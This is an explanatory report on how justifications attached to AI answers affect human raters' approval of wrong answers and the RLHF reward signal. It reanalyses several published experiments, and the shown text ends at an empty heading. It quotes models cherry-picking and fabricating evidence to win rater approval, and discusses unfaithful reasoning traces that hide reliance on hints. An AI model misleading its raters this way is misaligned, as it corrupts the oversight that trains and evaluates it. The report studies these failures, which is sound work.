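# How attached justifications affect human raters' approval of wrong AI answers

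## The rating task and the choice of what raters see

Developers of AI systems employ people, called raters, to judge the answers those systems produce. A rater reads a question and the answer given by a language model (a program that generates text, such as the one behind ChatGPT), then records whether the answer is right or wrong, or whether it is better or worse than another answer. Developers use some of these verdicts to measure how good a model is and others to train it. Someone has to decide whether the rater sees the answer alone or with a justification, which is any text attached to an answer to support it. This choice affects which answers raters approve, and some of the answers they approve are wrong.

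### One item, two displays

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) includes several of the items that its raters judged. In one, the rater has a story on screen about the Belphins, who govern Earth, and must say whether they are robots or an alien race. The model chose the alien race, but the correct answer is robots.

Without a justification, this answer would be just "an alien race", and a rater who doesn't know the story would have to guess or look it up.

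The model also wrote a paragraph arguing that the text "clearly establishes the Belphins as an alien race", since they come from another solar system, are in charge of Earth and have a blue tower there. It quoted a Belphin who speaks of coming from beyond the stars and ruling by the power of love, and added that Belphins breathe a different air and have a different physiology. Wen and colleagues classify this as cherry-picking because the model took fragments of the story that suited its answer. Robots can come from beyond the stars too, so the quotation doesn't settle the question, but the rater has to notice that. The feedback on this paragraph was that it "provides the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct".

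Raters had three minutes per item. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 English words, which most people need about 15 minutes to read.

### Who rates, and why people do it at all

Raters range from paid professionals to volunteers. Recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, and platforms such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes others who do this work, including professionals going through layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs adding a side gig, and recent holders of advanced degrees who can't find other work. Google has thousands of "quality raters" who help test its search and AI results, and OpenAI has "AI trainers" in a similar role, according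 to Schwartz's *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (2026), which cites a report by 404 Media. Volunteers rate models on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read the outputs of two models and pick the better one. Wen and colleagues describe the people behind crowdsourced feedback of this kind as often untrained and anonymous, spending perhaps a minute on a judgement.

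Where a program can verify an answer, a developer can train on the result and needs no rater, so developers use human raters where no such check exists. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, add that judging an output is easier, faster and cheaper than writing a good one, and that a comparison of two outputs carries information that a single written example lacks. Because raters tend to get the questions that no program can check, a second check is unlikely to catch a wrong approval.

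Raters give their verdicts in different forms. The web edition of Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a screen from Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, in which the rater talks with a model, chooses between two possible answers, and can add notes or rate the whole conversation. Wen and colleagues instead asked raters how confident they were that the output was correct, in steps from 0% to 100%, and counted anything above 50% as approval. Both designs require a choice about what to show raters.

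### How approval becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that raters, or a model imitating them, score highly. First, raters judge a collection of outputs. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, the language model generates outputs, the reward model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Developers use a reward model because no company can pay people to read every output generated in this last step.

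When the raters compare answers in pairs, the usual link between their choices and a score is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ at

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}.$$

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Suppose raters compare two answers to the Belphin question, a wrong one with a fluent paragraph and a right one with a clumsy paragraph, and three in four prefer the wrong one. The fitted scores then put the wrong answer ahead by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points. If the display had led three in four to prefer the right answer, that answer would be ahead by the same amount.

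The score does not show why raters chose as they did. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* explains that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty and tone into one number, along with the rater's psychology, the interface, and the effect of how the comparison was framed. The display therefore affects the training data.

This is why an approved error does more harm in training than in a single conversation. Someone who accepts the Belphin answer in a chat is wrong about the Belphins, but when a rater accepts it, the reward model generalises from the mistake and then scores many outputs that no person reads. If raters often approve wrong answers with a certain kind of paragraph attached, optimisation will tend to produce more of that kind of paragraph. For example, Shah and colleagues describe a documented bias of reward models toward longer responses. Raters may have been rewarding informativeness,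 which goes with length, or they may have been tired and assumed that longer is better. In either case, a model can get a higher reward by writing more.

Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether the output is correct, whether raters say it is, and what score the reward model gives. Training can exploit the gap between the second and third, as with an older summarisation model that earned high automatic scores for barely readable summaries. People spot that failure as soon as they read the output. A gap between the first two is harder to notice because the developer's own quality checks also rely on human judgement. Approval rises, the model appears to have improved, and a developer who reads a few samples may be misled by the same paragraphs as the raters. Wen and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF can produce this result.

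Training also pushes the model away from correct answers if raters reject them because they look wrong.

### The kinds of justification

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, print the same answer with several kinds of justification, which makes the differences easy to see. The question, from an Indian engineering entrance exam, asks for the value of

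$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \frac{x^2 \cos x}{1 + e^x}\,dx.$$

The model's answer is $\pi^2/4 - 2$, which is correct. The bare answer is that expression, or just the letter of the multiple-choice option.

A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. The trace here is long and untidy. It includes a trick for integrals of this form, some doubt about the trick ("Is that property always valid?"), and a derivation of it. The model then integrates by parts twice, matches the result against the four options, and ends with how to format the output. A patient rater who knows calculus can follow all of it.

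A summary of the trace is a shorter text that another model writes from it. The one in this example is two paragraphs long and leaves out most of what a rater would want to check. It gives the trick without deriving it, and it replaces the trace's line-by-line integration with "After performing the necessary calculations, we find" and the result. Summaries matter in practice because, as Palod and colleagues note, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show their users summaries of the reasoning instead of the traces. A company rating its own model has the trace, though, and can show its raters either one.

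A post-hoc explanation is a justification written after the answer was fixed, to argue for it. Palod and colleagues gave a second model the question and the first model's answer, and told it to explain why the answer was correct. In the integral example, the result is a clean derivation with none of the trace's hesitations. The second model got the same instruction when the answer was wrong, so it argued for wrong answers too. The Belphin paragraph is also a post-hoc explanation, since the model states its choice first and then argues for it.

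### Stated reasoning and actual reasoning

A justification may not describe how the model reached its answer, though readers naturally assume it does. A second model that writes a post-hoc explanation had no part in producing the answer. There is also a good deal of evidence that a model's own reasoning trace can misrepresent how it reached its answer. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) collects cases in which irrelevant cues, such as the order of the multiple-choice options, changed a model's answer, and the model then wrote a logical-sounding rationale that left out the cue. Models that receive the answer as a hint often invent a derivation that leads to it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a test in which reasoning models acknowledged their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. A trace can also continue long after the model has settled on its answer, according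 to work reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which also mentions evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to do the task.

How much an unfaithful trace matters depends on how the rater uses it. A rater who can follow integration by parts can check every line of the integral derivation, and if the lines hold, the answer is right, whatever computation produced it. An unfaithful trace therefore does that rater little harm. The risk is to raters who can't follow the steps and who treat careful-looking work as a sign that the model was careful.

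### Two opposed expectations

One expectation is that reasoning lets raters find the flaw in a wrong answer. An argument for a false conclusion must contain a false premise or a bad step, and writing the argument out lets a rater see the fault. The bare answer "an alien race" has no step to inspect. Shah and colleagues take this view of reasoning traces. They argue that understanding how a system reasons makes it much easier to oversee, and that traces should be reasonably legible, even if not entirely faithful, because models train on so much human writing. Reasoning can also keep raters from rejecting a correct answer. Shah and colleagues give the example of a person judging a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. A strong move may look like a blunder, and without the reasons for it, the person might well mark it down.

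The other expectation is that attached reasoning makes raters more likely to approve a wrong answer. A language model writes as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one, and people short of time use shortcuts, such as approving text because it is assertive or long. Shah and colleagues also warn that a rater "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may defer every time, which would leave little point in having a rater. In another item from Wen and colleagues, on the funding of open-access journals, the model supported its wrong answer with figures in the billions of dollars for the British and American economies. Wen and colleagues report that the model fabricated this evidence. The rater agreed with the answer and cited the statistics.

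Both expectations are plausible, and the same model-written paragraph could produce either result. Which one holds probably depends on checkability, meaning how easily a rater can confirm or refute an answer with what is on the screen. A rater who has the whole Belphin story and an afternoon can use the quotations in the model's paragraph as starting points for checking the answer, while a rater with three minutes is more likely to accept them in place of checking.

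### The order of the decision

The best first step in choosing a display is to measure how the justification changes approval rates, separately for correct and wrong answers. Otherwise, a display that makes raters more likely to approve everything would look like an improvement on any set of mostly correct answers. The next step is to find out whether the raters can check the material in the time they have, because findings from raters who can check don't apply to raters who can't.

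If the ratings will be used for RLHF, the developer then has to allow for the justifications changing as training pushes the model toward these raters' approval. A measurement taken before training won't reflect that change. Comparing displays is worthwhile only after that. Besides showing all or none of the reasoning, a developer can show part of it, present the case against the answer beside the case for it, or withhold the reasoning until the rater has given a first verdict. The last step is a pilot with the developer's own raters and questions, since the published experiments used other people, other tasks and, in most cases, older models.

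## Measuring what the reasoning does to approvals

Most researchers compare two displays by counting how often raters reach the right verdict with each. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers on when people follow AI advice. Sixteen measured the accuracy of the final decision, 13 measured overreliance (accepting wrong AI answers), and only eight measured underreliance (rejecting correct ones).

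Rater accuracy is a poor measure of a justification's effect because a justification can make raters more likely to approve any answer, right or wrong. This raises accuracy on correct answers and lowers it on wrong ones, so the overall score depends on the proportion of each in the test. If 95% of the answers are correct, a rater who approves everything without reading it scores 95%.

### True approvals and false approvals

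Separating the effects takes two numbers. The true approval rate, H, is the share of correct answers that raters approve. The false approval rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that they approve. If a share $q$ of the answers is correct, accuracy is

$$qH + (1-q)(1-F).$$

Unlike accuracy, H and F don't change merely because someone adds more correct answers of the same kind to the test.

A justification can raise both rates, and then it isn't obvious whether raters have become better judges or just more generous ones. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for how people pick out a signal from noise, offers a way to tell. It assumes that every answer leaves the rater with an impression of how right it looks. Correct answers usually look better on average, but the two groups overlap, and the rater approves whatever looks better than some threshold. Discrimination, written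 d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that correct and wrong answers make. Leniency is a matter of where the rater puts the threshold, and its measure is c:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}.$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left, so $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. A d′ of 0 means raters approve wrong answers as often as correct ones, and a negative d′ means they approve wrong ones more often. A negative c means raters lean toward approving, a positive c means they lean toward rejecting, and a c of 0 is neutral.

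The table gives invented figures for a bare answer and for three justifications that might accompany it.

| Display | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy, half of answers correct | Accuracy, 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 | 60% | 60% |
| Justification that raises leniency | 77% | 59% | 0.51 | −0.48 | 59% | 73% |
| Justification that raises discrimination | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 | 70% | 70% |
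| Justification that raises both | 84% | 48% | 1.04 | −0.47 | 68% | 81% |

On a test where 90% of the answers are correct, the justification that only makes raters more lenient scores 73%, and the one that only makes them better judges scores 70%, even though raters approve nearly twice as many wrong answers with the first. On a test where half the answers are correct, the lenient justification looks slightly worse than no justification. In the bottom row, raters discriminate twice as well as they do with bare answers (d′) but still approve more wrong answers (F), because they have also become more lenient.

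The bell-curve model makes the simplifying assumption that impressions of correct and wrong answers are equally spread out. Also, $z$ is infinite when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, which happens easily in small tests. It is therefore safer to report H and F themselves and use d′ and c to interpret them.

### Kim and colleagues' experiment

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports both rates with and without a justification. The researchers publicly registered their design and analysis plan before collecting data. Their final sample was 308 American adults from Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether a cockroach or a moon jellyfish went to space first. For each question, they saw one response from a fictional AI system named Theta.

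Kim and colleagues varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether an explanation came with it, and whether the response listed clickable sources. This 2×2×2 design gives eight kinds of response, and every participant saw each kind once. Theta was therefore wrong half the time, but participants were not told this and received no feedback during the task. They could open the source links but were told not to search the web. Because each question had only two possible answers, giving the same answer as Theta amounts to approving its answer, so the agreement rates can serve as H and F.

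For every question, Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT write post-hoc explanations of up to 180 words, first for why the correct answer was correct and then for why the wrong answer was correct. To make the version without an explanation, they deleted the explanation and kept the answer, so the two versions differed only in the explanation. However, the researchers had requested the wrong answers, and a model's spontaneous mistakes could be more or less convincing.

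When no sources were shown, explanations raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. The next table also includes the displays with sources. Kim and colleagues report the rates; the d′ and c values are this report's calculation from them.

| Display | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
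| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The explanation mostly made people more lenient. An earlier fact-checking study by Chenglei Si and others, with 16 people per condition, had suggested the same. Discrimination also rose slightly in Kim and colleagues' data, but that rise is doubtful. If it were real, explanations would affect agreement differently for correct and wrong answers, and Kim and colleagues report no statistically significant difference of that kind, though they do report one for sources. The 4.6-point rise in F is also uncertain. Each cell of the design holds 308 judgements, which gives the rise a standard error of roughly 3 points, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 11 points.

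Other measurements suggest that participants didn't use the explanations much to check the answers. They spent about a minute per question with or without one. On a seven-point scale for how well the response justified its answer, explanations averaged 5.52 for correct answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made participants more confident in their final answers, whether the explained answer was correct or wrong. Participants usually wrote down a follow-up question they would like to ask after a bare answer, but did so only 28% of the time after an explanation. Twenty-eight participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one complained that "one sentence answers felt incomplete". Part of the gap may therefore come from participants penalizing bare answers, and raters who see bare answers all day might penalize them less.

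Sources, by contrast, raised H and lowered F, by 10 points when no explanation came with them. They give the rater something outside the model to check against, but the effect is a little surprising because 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When participants did open one beside a wrong answer, they got the question right 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% when they didn't. People who click may be more careful to begin with, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The links were also real and led to mostly accurate pages, and Kim and colleagues warn that AI systems don't always provide links like these.

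In three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, ChatGPT contradicted itself. The explanation for the wrong Brazil answer gave populations of over 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, then concluded that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations drew 69.7% agreement, against 83.3% for those with consistent ones, pooling the displays with and without sources. This is the experiment's best evidence that written reasoning exposes errors. However, it rests on three questions, and Kim and colleagues noticed the contradictions after generating the text instead of planting them, so those three wrong answers may have been less believable for other reasons. Most responses also still agreed with the wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves, even though the Brazil contradiction takes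 only one division to find.

All of these figures depend on the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues wanted questions that people couldn't answer from memory. They wrote 32, using National Geographic Kids books of surprising facts, tested them on 50 people who had no help, and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. On such questions people do worse than chance, and the wrong answer often sounds right, which is why bare wrong answers drew more agreement than bare correct ones and d′ starts below zero. The choice of questions probably affects the size of the changes too. Correct answers looked wrong, so explanations had plenty of room to raise agreement with them, while F started at 78% and had less room to rise. On questions where people already doubt the wrong answer, explanations might well do less good and more harm.

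Comparing these figures with other published ones requires checking which cases the researchers counted. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formulas for d′ and c, but includes only cases in which a person's own judgement differed from the AI's. Across ten datasets, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to book reviews, people who disagreed with a correct AI adopted its answer 34% of the time, and people who disagreed with a wrong one adopted its answer about 20% of the time, giving a d′ of 0.43 and a c of +0.63. By this count people look strict, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants look lenient. At least part of the difference comes from leaving out everyone who agreed with the AI from the start. The overall rates are more useful to a developer, because every approval goes into the data, including those from raters who would have given the same answer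 anyway.

### When the gain outweighs the harm

When an explanation raises both H and F, the developer gets more correct approvals but also more wrong ones. Whether the gain outweighs the harm depends on how many of the answers are correct and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that researchers should value an explanation by how much it improves results on a stated decision with stated payoffs, because properties such as faithfulness are only weakly tied to what people use explanations for. In signal detection theory, the best threshold for a person working alone also depends on the values of the four possible outcomes (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019). For a rater, these outcomes are approving or rejecting an answer that is correct or wrong.

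The rule below applies this idea to raters. Its derivation and all numbers calculated from it are original to this report, but the input rates come from Kim and colleagues.

Let rejecting a correct answer cost 1 unit and approving a wrong one cost $k$ units. A share $q$ of the answers is correct, and raters reject a share $1-H$ of those. The remaining $1-q$ are wrong, and raters approve a share F of them. The average cost per answer is then

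$$q(1-H) + k(1-q)F.$$

Write $\Delta H$ and $\Delta F$ for the amounts by which a justification raises the two rates. Showing it lowers the cost of missed correct answers by $q\,\Delta H$ and raises the cost of false approvals by $k(1-q)\,\Delta F$. So the developer should show the justification if

$$q\,\Delta H > k(1-q)\,\Delta F.$$

In Kim and colleagues' results without sources, $\Delta H$ is 0.110 and $\Delta F$ is 0.046. If both mistakes are equally bad ($k = 1$), showing the explanation does more good than harm once more than about 29% of the answers are correct. If half the answers are correct, it does more good than harm as long as approving a wrong answer is less than about 2.4 times as bad as failing to approve a correct one.

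Now suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers are correct. Raters would approve about 605 of the correct answers and 78 of the wrong ones without explanations, and about 704 and 83 with them. The developer gains 99 correct approvals and between four and five false ones, so showing explanations is worthwhile unless a false approval is more than about 21 times as bad as a missed correct one. The case for showing explanations gets stronger as the model improves, because there are fewer wrong answers to approve.

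The factor of 21 is uncertain because the data don't rule out a true rise in F as large as the rise in H. In that case, the factor would drop to 9, and with half the answers correct it would drop from 2.4 to 1. The effect of an explanation also depends on what else is on the screen. For raters who already have sources, adding an explanation raised H by 6.5 points and F by 8.7, so at $k = 1$ it passes the test only if more than about 57% of the answers are correct. Adding sources to a bare answer raised H and lowered F, which passes the test at any values of $q$ and $k$.

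There is no standard value for $k$, so it is more useful to work out the break-even value and ask whether the real $k$ could be that high. In RLHF, $k$ probably exceeds 1, because the reward model generalises from an approved error to outputs that nobody reads. Training on rejected correct answers also does damage, so $k$ is not enormous. $q$ should be the share of correct answers among the questions that raters actually get. This is probably lower than the model's overall accuracy, because many easily checked questions go to programs instead of raters.

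The rule shows which of two displays is better, but both can be bad. In the example with 90% correct answers, raters who see explanations reject about 196 correct answers and approve 83 wrong ones, for 279 mistakes. A developer who approved all 1,000 unread would make 100. Guo and colleagues recommend comparing performance with the best result possible from taking the same action in every case. With explanations alone, Kim and colleagues' participants do worse than that benchmark at every value of $q$ and $k$, because their F is higher than their H. This is because the questions were chosen for being misleading, and professional raters on their own subject should do far better. But a developer who finds F above H in a test of its own raters has a more serious problem than the choice of display.

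The calculation also assumes that raters judge each answer as right or wrong. If they instead compare two answers that both come with justifications, a general readiness to approve mostly cancels out, and the relevant measure is how often they pick the correct answer over the wrong one.

### Choosing the control condition

Measuring how a justification affects approval requires comparing ratings of an answer shown with its justification to ratings of the same answer shown alone. Many experiments on explanations instead tested whether AI helps people decide, and their baseline was a person with no AI. That comparison combines the effect of seeing the model's answer with the effect of seeing its reasons.

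In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) had 300 people predict either whether someone earned a high income, using census data, or whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction along with a simple rule explaining it. On the income task, people who saw predictions and explanations were clearly more accurate than people working alone, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the prediction ($p = 0.28$). On the reoffending task, none of the three groups differed significantly. Alufaisan and colleagues note that without the prediction-only group, they might reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that explanations improve decisions.

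The same problem affects work with language models. Berger and colleagues reuse data from a 2024 experiment by DeVerna and others, in which some people judged news headlines alone and others saw fact-checking text from ChatGPT. The difference between those groups can't show whether the verdict or the accompanying text changed people's minds. Asking for a judgement before and after the AI's contribution doesn't fix this either. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded expert trivia teams' guesses before they saw suggestions from AI teammates, and counted underreliance (3.9%) separately from overreliance (1.7%), which is good practice. However, every suggestion came with an explanation and a confidence score, so the figures don't separate the effects of the three.

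A rater's job is to judge the model's answer, so a condition in which the rater doesn't see that answer isn't a useful baseline. The useful comparison holds the question, the answer, the time limit and the reference material fixed, and adds or removes only the justification. Guo and colleagues similarly define the value of an explanation as what people gain when they receive it in addition to the case and the model's prediction. They also prove that an ideal reasoner who already has everything the model had gains nothing from an explanation computed from the same material, so any benefit must come from helping people use information that they would otherwise miss. A language model's explanation can also help by adding facts that the rater never had, such as the year of a space mission. But a rater who can't look those facts up must rely on the model being judged for their accuracy.

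### What "false trust" leaves out

Palod and colleagues report a measure that they call false trust, which is the share of approved answers that are wrong. In terms of the approval rates it is

$$\frac{(1-q)F}{qH + (1-q)F}.$$

False trust is the share of approved answers that are wrong, whereas F is the share of wrong answers that raters approve. False trust has H in its denominator, so it falls whenever H grows by a larger proportion than F, even if raters approve more wrong answers than before.

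This happened in Palod and colleagues' own experiment, in which half the answers were correct. Adding a post-hoc explanation lowered false trust from 47.3% to 43.9% but raised F from 54.2% to 58.0%. H rose more, from 60.4% to 74.0%, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of approvals. Out of 1,000 answers, those raters would approve about 271 wrong ones without the explanation and 290 with it. The same reversal appears in Kim and colleagues' data, where explanations lowered false trust from about 54% to 51% but raised F by 4.6 points.

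False trust is useful to a developer who trains only on approved answers and wants to know what share of them are wrong. It is misleading for comparing displays unless F is reported with it, and it is no use for comparing experiments with different shares of correct answers. If 90% of Theta's answers had been correct and Kim and colleagues' participants had approved correct and wrong answers at the rates they actually did, false trust would have been about 11% instead of 54%, even though they would still have approved 78% of the wrong bare answers.

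## Raters who cannot check the reasoning

Many raters can't check the reasoning they read because they lack the training, time or reference material. Researchers in explainable AI, a field that tries to make AI systems' outputs understandable to users, long expected explanations to help such people anyway. They thought readers would be wary of an answer if its explanation made no sense and reassured if it did.

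### The early hope for explanations

By 2020, experiments on tasks from spotting fake hotel reviews to predicting house prices had found that people decided more accurately when an AI system explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed eight of these experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that in every one the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. In one of the hotel-review experiments, people working alone classified 51.1% of the reviews correctly, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. When the AI is that much better than the people it advises, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing from the explanation.

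Bansal and colleagues therefore designed a test that did not reward blind agreement with the AI. They recruited 1,626 people on Amazon's crowdwork site, Mechanical Turk, and kept about 100 per display after screening. Some participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was mostly positive or mostly negative. Others answered 20 logic questions like those in the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The AI scored 84% on the reviews, while people in pilot tests scored 87% on beer and 85% on books. On the LSAT questions, the AI scored 65% and people scored 67%. Participants who judged reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI.

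Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and a confidence percentage, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the recommendation. For the LSAT questions, the researchers found no program that could write a reasonable argument, so one of them wrote arguments of at most two sentences by hand. They condensed a prep book's explanations for the correct options and made up supporting arguments in the same style for the wrong ones.

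Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence figure alone and 88% when highlighting explained the recommendation. But explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right (higher H) and, on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, less accurate when it was wrong (higher F). Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations should be "informative, instead of just convincing".

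The book reviews, where people could most easily see for themselves that the AI was wrong, were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its recommendation were about 5 points more accurate than people who saw only the confidence figure. Bansal and colleagues suggest this happened because the AI's mistakes on book reviews were mostly on items that people found easy. Participants learned after each item whether they had been right, so they saw the AI make obvious mistakes and stopped deferring to it. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the people judging book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those answering LSAT questions.

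Only 17 people in that sample (5%) described using an explanation to check the AI's reasoning. Bansal and colleagues think checking was rarest on the LSAT questions because it takes the most work there. Their baseline included a confidence score, which raters of language models don't usually get, so the experiment measured what explanations add to an answer with a confidence score, not to an answer alone.

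### Later tests with language models

Language models removed the need for hand-written arguments, and most later experiments have found something similar. In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of advice from AI systems that use more than one kind of input, found that explanations raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 or 3.8 points, depending on how the advice was laid out. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain must therefore have come from people following right advice more often.

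*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both specialists and novices. The researchers collected replies in which tutors praised a student for solving a maths problem. By the standard in their training material, good praise credits something specific that the student did, especially effort, so "good job" doesn't qualify. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist decided which replies met the standard. Then 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, the recruitment site that Kim and colleagues used, judged the replies with and without help from GPT-4. Each participant judged 20 replies with each display, and the AI's label was right for 16 of each 20.

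In this task, the participant in effect approves or rejects the AI's label. Because there are only two possible labels, the published error rates convert directly into H and F, which can then be used to calculate d′ and c.

| Raters | Display | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | AI label only | 79.4% | 66.0% | 0.41 | −0.62 |
| Tutors | Label and written reasoning | 84.4% | 75.0% | 0.34 | −0.84 |
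| Crowdworkers | AI label only | 86.6% | 75.5% | 0.42 | −0.90 |
| Crowdworkers | Label and written reasoning | 88.5% | 79.7% | 0.37 | −1.02 |

Discrimination is low in all four rows and hardly changes, while leniency rises with the reasoning in both groups. Statistical tests on all the displays that included reasoning support this. Written reasoning significantly raised overreliance and lowered underreliance, but had no significant effect on accuracy. Tutors spent about 6 seconds on a reply with only the label and 10 with the reasoning, while crowdworkers spent about 7 and 12.

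With both groups combined, showing the reasoning raised H by 3.4 points and F by 6.6. Since 80% of the labels here were right, under the cost rule from the previous section, showing the reasoning is worthwhile only if a false approval is less than about twice as bad as a missed correct answer. A developer collecting training data could easily consider a false approval worse than that.

The tutors' expertise didn't let them check the AI. Without any AI label, they judged 69.6% of the replies correctly, compared with 71.4% for the crowdworkers. But the tutors overrode the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Showing the AI's reasoning removed much of that difference, raising the tutors' approval of wrong labels by 9 points and the crowdworkers' by 4. A developer who hires specialists for their scepticism may lose some of it by showing them the AI's reasoning.

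Most of the harm came from the wrong label itself. On the replies that the AI got wrong, participants without AI help were also wrong about 53% of the time. Seeing the wrong label raised this to 71%, and adding written reasoning raised it to 77%. These mistakes were defined by expert judgement, and the two senior tutors sometimes disagreed.

### Hard science problems with five displays

Palod and colleagues tried to ensure that raters could not check the answers independently. They took mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE-Bench, which is based on an Indian engineering entrance exam, and recruited high school graduates through Prolific. These participants had studied the subjects but mostly couldn't solve problems at that level. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose traces anyone can read.

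Each participant saw only one of five displays, with 25 people per display. The displays were the bare answer, the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided post-hoc explanation, and a set of arguments for and against the answer. Each participant judged eight answers, four correct and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. They used shared problems so that a display wouldn't look better just because its group had drawn easier ones. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

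The approval rates below are from the paper, and the d′ and c values follow from them.

| Display | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

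Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept answers whether or not the answers are correct. As the previous section showed, the one-sided explanation raised approval of both correct and wrong answers. But the paper's table doesn't support the conclusion about the trace. People who saw the trace approved 15 percentage points more of the correct answers than people who saw the bare answer, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. Taken at face value, these results make the trace the most informative of the five displays, slightly ahead of the arguments for and against, which the paper recommends.

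In the paper's own figures, false trust was 47.3% for bare answers and between 40.9% and 43.9% for the other four displays, although the paper also describes the arguments for and against as the only display that reduced it. With the summary, as with the arguments for and against, people accepted more correct answers and rejected more wrong ones than with bare answers.

However, the experiment is too small to settle any of this. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers per display, two values of F have to differ by roughly 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and the largest gap in the table is 11. The rise in H with the trace is just large enough to pass the same test, but only if the judgements are independent, which they may not be because each person made eight. The trace's advantage over the bare answer in d′ is 0.42, with a standard error of about 0.26, and its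 shift in c is about as uncertain. So these data can't show whether the trace made people better judges or only more lenient.

The trace and the two-sided arguments gave the same overall accuracy, 60.4%, but people who saw the two-sided arguments approved about 7 percentage points fewer of both the correct and the wrong answers. If half the answers are correct, the two displays do almost equally well when approving a wrong answer is as bad as failing to approve a correct one, and the two-sided arguments do better when it is worse. If 90% of the answers are correct, the two-sided arguments do better only when approving a wrong answer is more than about nine times as bad.

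None of these groups did well. If approving a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one, raters who perform like the trace group do better than approving everything unread only when fewer than about 65% of the answers are correct. Above that, they reject more correct answers than wrong ones. Chen and colleagues' participants were also less accurate, on average, than the AI's labels alone, whichever display they saw.

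### Familiarity with the problem

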